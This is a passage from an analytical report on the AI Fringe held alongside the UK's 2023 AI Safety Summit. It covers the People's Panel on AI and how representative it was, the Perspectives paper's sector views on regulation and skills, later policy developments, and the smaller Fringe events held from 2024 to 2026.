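7. Transparency from everyone involved at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that protects intellectual property but allows people to examine what went wrong.

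The members did not want AI to replace judges or jurors, deepen inequality or take over where human contact serves society better. According to the Perspectives paper, they also wanted binding rules with penalties, and asked why the UK was not moving towards them as the European Union was.

#### Their verdict on the week

The Panel reviewed the Fringe and the summit together. Members were glad to hear about creative industries, education, jobs, elections and the need for regulation. They also welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's recognition of AI safety, the comparisons with nuclear power and airlines, and the acknowledgement that not everyone thinks AI is a good idea.

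The members had wanted more on climate, the power that technologists hold, current harms from social media and how to involve citizens. They had also wanted to hear about practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. They wanted governments to take both current harms and extreme risks seriously, whereas the open letter and the rival events largely treated the attention to extreme risks as a distraction.

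### What eleven people can and cannot show

The Panel is good evidence that a mixed group of volunteers can follow a technical policy debate and contribute to it within a week. Connected by Data put the project together in six weeks, faster than usual for this kind of work. Henrietta Hopkins of Hopkins Van Mil had worried that the pace would not do deliberation justice, but later said it had created momentum and that the team had kept to its principles.

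The 11 members' views are poor evidence of what the British public thinks. Even a random poll of 11 people would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. These 11 came from an opt-in list and volunteered a week of their time, so they were probably more interested in public affairs than most people. None came from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The AI Fringe organisations acknowledged in the Perspectives paper that "no one group can speak for the entire public" and that the members did not agree on everything.

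The same chapter claims that people who knew little about AI on Monday could add insights to the debate by Friday. This overstates the change a little, since the organisers had deliberately recruited some people who already felt confident explaining AI. Their account of members moving from fear to hope is plausible, but it is based mainly on what members and facilitators said. One member said they were still "on the fence", with different hopes and concerns from before.

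Connected by Data also had a cause to promote, since it campaigns for public participation. It coordinated the letter against the summit, chose much of what the Panel saw and edited the Panel's chapter in the Perspectives paper. Two of the seven recommendations are for more citizen involvement in the UK, and one of these is for the Panel itself to continue. The setting favoured such recommendations, though people who have just enjoyed taking part might well make them unprompted. The outside facilitator and independent evaluator were sensible safeguards, but a Fringe partner that supported the project paid the evaluator.

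### Watching, speaking and influencing decisions

The Fringe was most useful to people who wanted to watch, since they could follow sessions in person or online. One fringe activity, ai@cam's *The Hopes and Fears Lab* (2023), was free and required no booking. But Thursday's programme at the library ran from 08:30 to 16:30, so many workers would have needed a day off to hear the discussion about the future of work. No breakdown of the audience by occupation, income or region has been found, so it is unclear how many people from the affected communities came.

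The evidence about speakers is mixed. Linda Bonyo raised the exclusion of African lawyers, and Hollie Hamblett represented consumers. At Queen Mary's event on 2 November, the children's rights campaigner Beeban Kidron criticised the neglect of children's needs (Queen Mary University of London, 2023). These speakers were professionals speaking for others, whereas the Panel's members spoke for themselves, but mainly from the floor and at their own presentation. People from Google, Mozilla, techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute responded to that presentation, and Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the members it was the most important AI event of the week for him to attend.

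Nothing on record shows that the Fringe changed a decision at Bletchley. The Panel could not have done so, because it finished its recommendations the day after the summit ended. It did meet one official, Arthur, but no account connects that conversation to the summit's conclusions.

Public participation came up in the first day's roundtables at Bletchley, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). A group chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University concluded that governments should include a wide cross-section of citizens, for example on advisory boards. Angela McLean's group agreed that scientists and policymakers needed to hear from the public. Neither group's summary mentions the Fringe or the Panel, and the government published the summaries as a record of discussion, not as its policy.

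Schaake criticised the summit in The Citizens' press release on 30 October, and spoke at the Fringe on 2 November with Panel members in the audience. As an invited expert who attended all three events, she thus brought the case for involving citizens to the summit. The open letter may have made other delegates more receptive. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, was among those who told Computer Weekly they wanted more involvement from trade unions and other communities in future, but the article does not attribute this view to the letter.

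### What the Panel led to

Connected by Data had not planned to keep the Panel going, but most members wanted to continue, so it supported monthly video meetings until March 2024. Two members, Janet and Sharif, presented the recommendations at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023. Janet also spoke at a school conference in Truro, and Margaret joined a panel at the Alan Turing Institute's AI UK conference in March. Connected by Data's *AI UK Conference* (2024) describes delegates coming up after that session.

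The organisers used the experience to press for similar panels elsewhere. In a policy brief, summarised in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7*, they asked event organisers to run a public review alongside future summits, sponsors to pay for it, and decision-makers to use the results. In the bulletin, they also appealed for a sponsor for the Panel's further work.

Public Voices in AI offered a longer-lasting opportunity. This research project ran from April 2024 to March 2025 under Responsible AI UK, a Fringe partner, and commissioned Connected by Data to run an advisory panel of six people with experience of public engagement on AI. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* lists them as Margaret, Sharif, Adam, Samer, Farheen and Cameron. The first three appear to be members of the original Panel.

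This group advised researchers while their work was under way, discussing which uses of AI a survey should ask about and which communities the proposed studies had missed. A researcher quoted in the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* said the project's evidence review had "benefited enormously" from the panel's input. In November 2024 the six also met government officials to comment on early designs for a new digital centre of government. Connected by Data does not report whether the officials changed anything as a result.

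## How was the Fringe received, and what followed?

The Fringe drew little press coverage of its own. *AI governance*, a preview in the London business newspaper City AM, repeated the organisers' aims without assessing them. It also described events throughout October, starting with roundtables at the Alan Turing Institute and the British Academy. Both institutions held roundtables for the government's consultation before the summit, so the newspaper probably confused the two programmes.

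In its newsletter, Connected by Data collected dozens of articles about the week, from outlets including the Financial Times, the Guardian, Politico, Time and Wired. None of the headlines mentions the Fringe, though some of the articles may. Most are about the summit, and Connected by Data notes that the open letter's arguments appeared in much of that coverage. Some journalists used the Fringe to find people to interview. Alexander Norén of the Swedish public broadcaster SVT, for example, spoke to Neff there about the risks and opportunities of AI.

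The fullest outside review, Bergson's (2023) *Event Report* for the picture-industry site Photo Archive News, covers only two sessions, Friday's discussions of AI and creative work. Bergson called both "valuable" and thought that AI could help artists tell stories in different ways, but worried that it might lead to "the death of copyright". One suggestion was to use the prompts behind an AI-generated image to work out which artists had inspired it. Bergson thought this would be hard to do efficiently, and that any industry code of conduct would probably need international enforcement.

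### Verdicts from organisers, partners and speakers

Almost all the other published assessments come from people who were involved in the event, and most are favourable. In the foreword to the Perspectives paper, the AI Fringe organisations wrote that the event had "succeeded in bringing diverse views together". The paper's industry contributors took the event's success as a sign that different parts of society wanted to discuss AI. Neither group supported this with attendance figures or a survey of participants.

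The DRCF, whose chief executive spoke on Thursday, praised a "full and varied agenda". Digital Science, a research technology company, hosted one of the listed events. In *FuturePub London*, it noted that critics had faulted the closed summit for its narrow range of participants, and wrote that "luckily" the Fringe had also taken place.

Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, was more reserved. Neff was also an insider, who spoke on a Fringe panel and led the strategy group of Responsible AI UK, a Fringe partner. After hearing Linda Bonyo describe the visa problems of African lawyers, Neff wrote that a key lesson was "what is lost when we close access to these conversations". Over dinner on Thursday, Neff and other attendees of the two events agreed that both showed how much work remained.

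There is no known published criticism of Milltown Partners' role as convenor. Some of the people most likely to object to corporate influence were involved in the Fringe. Rachel Coldicutt, who organised a rival forum, spoke on a Fringe panel, and Coldicutt's organisation Promising Trouble contributed to the Perspectives paper. These participants evidently found the Fringe useful, but they may not have approved of a communications firm running it. Few outsiders wrote about the event, so the lack of criticism is only weak evidence that nobody minded.

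Attendance figures are scarce too. Digital Science's FuturePub event ran out of its initial 250 tickets, and about 180 people came, a record for the series. They included civil servants, researchers, healthcare professionals and start-up founders. No attendance total was found for the British Library sessions, and no viewing figures were found for the recordings.

### The Perspectives paper

The organisers published the Perspectives paper while the government was responding to a consultation on its 2023 white paper, which set out its approach to regulating AI. They wanted to show policymakers where each sector agreed and where differences remained.

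| Chapter | Editor or compiler | Where the views came from |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | Responsible AI UK, with the Alan Turing Institute | Contributions to the Fringe, roundtables, interviews and written submissions |
| Civil society | Ada Lovelace Institute | Six organisations: the institute itself, the Open Data Institute, Promising Trouble, Connected by Data, Colorintech and the Institute for the Future of Work |
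| Industry | Faculty | Discussions among industry partners, and remarks made at the Fringe |
| People's Panel | Connected by Data | The Panel's deliberations |

The industry chapter does not list the companies that contributed, so readers cannot tell whether a given position came from Google DeepMind, a bank or a group of start-ups. Each of the three sector chapters carries a disclaimer that its views are a synthesis and do not belong to any specific organisation. The partner page has another disclaimer that the paper does not represent the views of any Fringe partner. According to the foreword, each chapter summarises a consensus within one sector, though its members still disagreed.

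These disclaimers probably helped the organisations agree on a text, but they mean that nobody can hold a particular company or charity to any of it. The paper is better evidence of what each sector's representatives could accept than of what any one of them believed.

#### Regulation

Civil society groups asked for a comprehensive new act of Parliament that would give regulators the power to obtain information about AI systems and enforce their decisions, and would place legal duties on those who develop, deploy or use AI. The groups wrote that there was strong evidence against relying on voluntary codes like those suggested at the summit, because such codes do not make companies put safety first. They also wanted clear ways for people to complain to regulators, and a wider remit for the AI Safety Institute.

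Industry contributors wanted rules that were "context-specific, risk-based, outcomes-focused" and written in close partnership with companies. They supported the government's plan to have existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, as long as those regulators had enough money, skill and authority. They suggested a special unit to decide where uses of AI that cut across several fields needed extra rules.

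In the industry chapter, contributors asked regulators to take the lead so that companies would not have to make judgements without guidance. They argued that businesses trade with one another because they know what the law allows, and that unclear rules on AI could undermine this trust. They also supported a right to redress for people affected by AI decisions, which is close to what civil society wanted on complaints.

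Academics concentrated on laws and standards for particular uses. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, recommended laws that define what AI may do in the justice system, and a body to oversee how police forces buy and use it. Other proposals included a framework for judging whether an AI system's intrusion on privacy is proportionate, and sharing data after crashes to improve automated vehicles. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested asking more generally who will benefit from a technology, who will bear its burdens and whether it is reversible.

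All three sectors therefore wanted more capable regulation, but they differed over whether it needed a new act and who should shape it. The disagreement about a new act may be smaller than it looks, because regulators sometimes need legislation to gain the "authority" that industry wanted them to have. The industry chapter does not explain where that authority would come from.

#### Skills and present-day harms

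Every sector wanted more training, though for different people. Academics worried about professionals who misread AI output. Oswald gave the example of the police, who must understand how reliable a result is before they can justify acting on it. Civil society groups wanted education for marginalised communities and a national strategy for technology that complements workers instead of replacing them. Industry contributors drew on a Startup Coalition plan for visas to attract skilled people from abroad, and suggested that the government learn from large companies that had retrained their staff quickly.

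The sectors also agreed that harms from existing AI systems deserved attention. Academics cited bias, loss of privacy and the online abuse of women, and civil society groups were concerned about discrimination and surveillance at work. Industry contributors saw addressing present concerns partly as a way to encourage adoption. They also warned that leaving underrepresented groups out of the debate could slow adoption and increase inequality. The sectors could disagree where protecting people means using less AI.

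### What became of the requests

According to the foreword, it was encouraging that the government's response to the white paper consultation reflected some issues raised at the Fringe, including bias, privacy and skills. The foreword does not claim that the Fringe caused this. Fairness was already one of the principles in the white paper, which the government had published seven months before the event.

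Civil society groups saw the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill as the only near-term chance to deal with AI harms in law. They objected that it would let companies train AI on data under looser controls, and wanted ministers to use it to strengthen regulators. The government described the bill in its notes as "co-designed with industry, for industry", according to Connected by Data's newsletter. The bill had not passed when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election, so it lapsed.

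The new Labour government replaced the earlier bill with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act gave the data protection regulator stronger investigative powers, including the power to require people to attend interviews. It also relaxed the limits on decisions made entirely by software, while keeping a right to human intervention. Both changes were already in the earlier bill, so neither is evidence that the Fringe had an effect.

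Civil society groups wanted the AI Safety Institute to look beyond frontier AI and to include AI's effects on work. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On bias, at least, the government moved away from what the groups had asked for. techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* describes the institute's continuing evaluation of frontier models as critical work.

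In November 2023, Labour's Steve Bassam told the House of Lords that a Labour government would "act swiftly" on AI regulation, according to Connected by Data. Labour won the election in July 2024 and promised legislation on the most powerful AI models. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, but by that December the UK still had no dedicated AI act. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

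### The Fringe after 2023

#### London, June 2024

The Fringe returned to the British Library on 5 June 2024, two weeks after the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted. *AI Fringe 2024* (Smith, 2024) describes a half-day event with two panels and a closing address about the next summit, in France. The first panel reviewed progress on AI safety, and the second discussed how to make AI responsible and trustworthy. The organisers again put recordings online.

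Smith lists the same three goals as in 2023, except that the second, to provide a platform for all communities, omits the earlier phrase about historically underrepresented ones. Smith may only have shortened the wording.

Neff spoke on the second panel with the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, Polly Curtis of the think tank Demos and Resham Kotecha of the Open Data Institute. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024), Neff criticised the Bletchley summit for neglecting civil society and the concerns of the global south. Many civil society bodies attended the summit, so the criticism about civil society is stronger if it refers to their influence rather than their attendance. Neff also wanted closer monitoring of how AI systems work in society, warned against giving a few American companies too much power, and advised asking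 front-line workers what happens when a new technology reaches their industry.

#### London and Paris, February 2025

The Fringe expanded again for the AI Action Summit in Paris, although accounts of its dates differ. *Pre-France AI Action Summit Webinar*, from the trade body techUK, advertised a London event from 10 to 12 February. Responsible AI UK's notice *AI Fringe 2025* (2025) calls 12 February "Day 2" and lists a programme from 08:30 to 17:30 at the British Library. techUK's *What do we expect from the France AI Action Summit* (2025) scheduled techUK's own Fringe panels at the library for 11 February. The library most likely hosted the Fringe on two days, 11 and 12 February.

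The techUK panels covered AI's spread through the economy and its use in public services. Speakers included Nigel Shadbolt, who had also taken part in 2023, and the Labour MP Kanishka Narayan. Responsible AI UK presented projects from Asia, Latin America and Africa, some of the regions whose absence Neff had criticised.

Feryal Clark, a technology minister, gave closing remarks. techUK's *AI Safety Summit: Day 5* (2025) reports that Clark promoted the government's plan to expand computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, create local AI "growth zones" and set up a council on AI's energy needs. The industry chapter of the Perspectives paper had included a request for affordable computing power a year earlier, but techUK does not link the plan to that request.

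The Fringe also held an event in Paris for the first time, a one-hour panel on trustworthy AI on 11 February. The invitation, Clifford Chance's *Delivering Trustworthy AI in Challenging Times* (2025), listed speakers from the French data protection authority, the AI company LightOn and the investment group SoftBank, with a Clifford Chance partner as moderator. Sabina Ciofu of techUK also spoke. The invitation described the Fringe's aim of including less represented voices, but none of these speakers came from a charity, union or community group.

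According to Clifford Chance, 25 other organisations supported the Fringe that year, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, neither of which is on the published partner list for 2023. At least two developers of frontier models, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now backed the event.

#### London, 2026

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to techUK's *AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Fringe and techUK held an evening debrief on it in London, with a panel discussion and a drinks reception. Milltown Partners promised speakers from civil society, industry, academia and the UK government who had been in India. The event was aimed at people who already worked in the field. The invitation offered a chance to meet "fellow leaders" in AI policy and practice, and people had to register to see the address.

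| Year | Length | Format | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Five days | Talks and panels at the British Library, with events elsewhere | Public sessions in person and online, with recordings |
| 2024 | Half a day | Two panels and a closing address | Recordings online |
| 2025 | Probably two days in London, and one hour in Paris | Panels and a minister's speech | Registration in London, limited places by invitation in Paris |
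| 2026 | One evening | One panel and drinks | Advance registration, with the address available only to those who registered |

The organisers have not explained why the later events were smaller. One likely reason is that the summits had moved abroad, which made a week of events in London harder to justify. The summits had also taken up more of the Fringe's subjects. The Paris organisers had working groups on the future of work, culture and AI in the public interest, and more than 800 people contributed to the preparations. Looking back from New Delhi, techUK (2026) described a shift in the summits' focus "from safety to competitive advantage". The Fringe began by broadening a debate about frontier risks, so it had less to add once governments broadened that debate themselves, although people who felt excluded in 2023 could still need a public platform.
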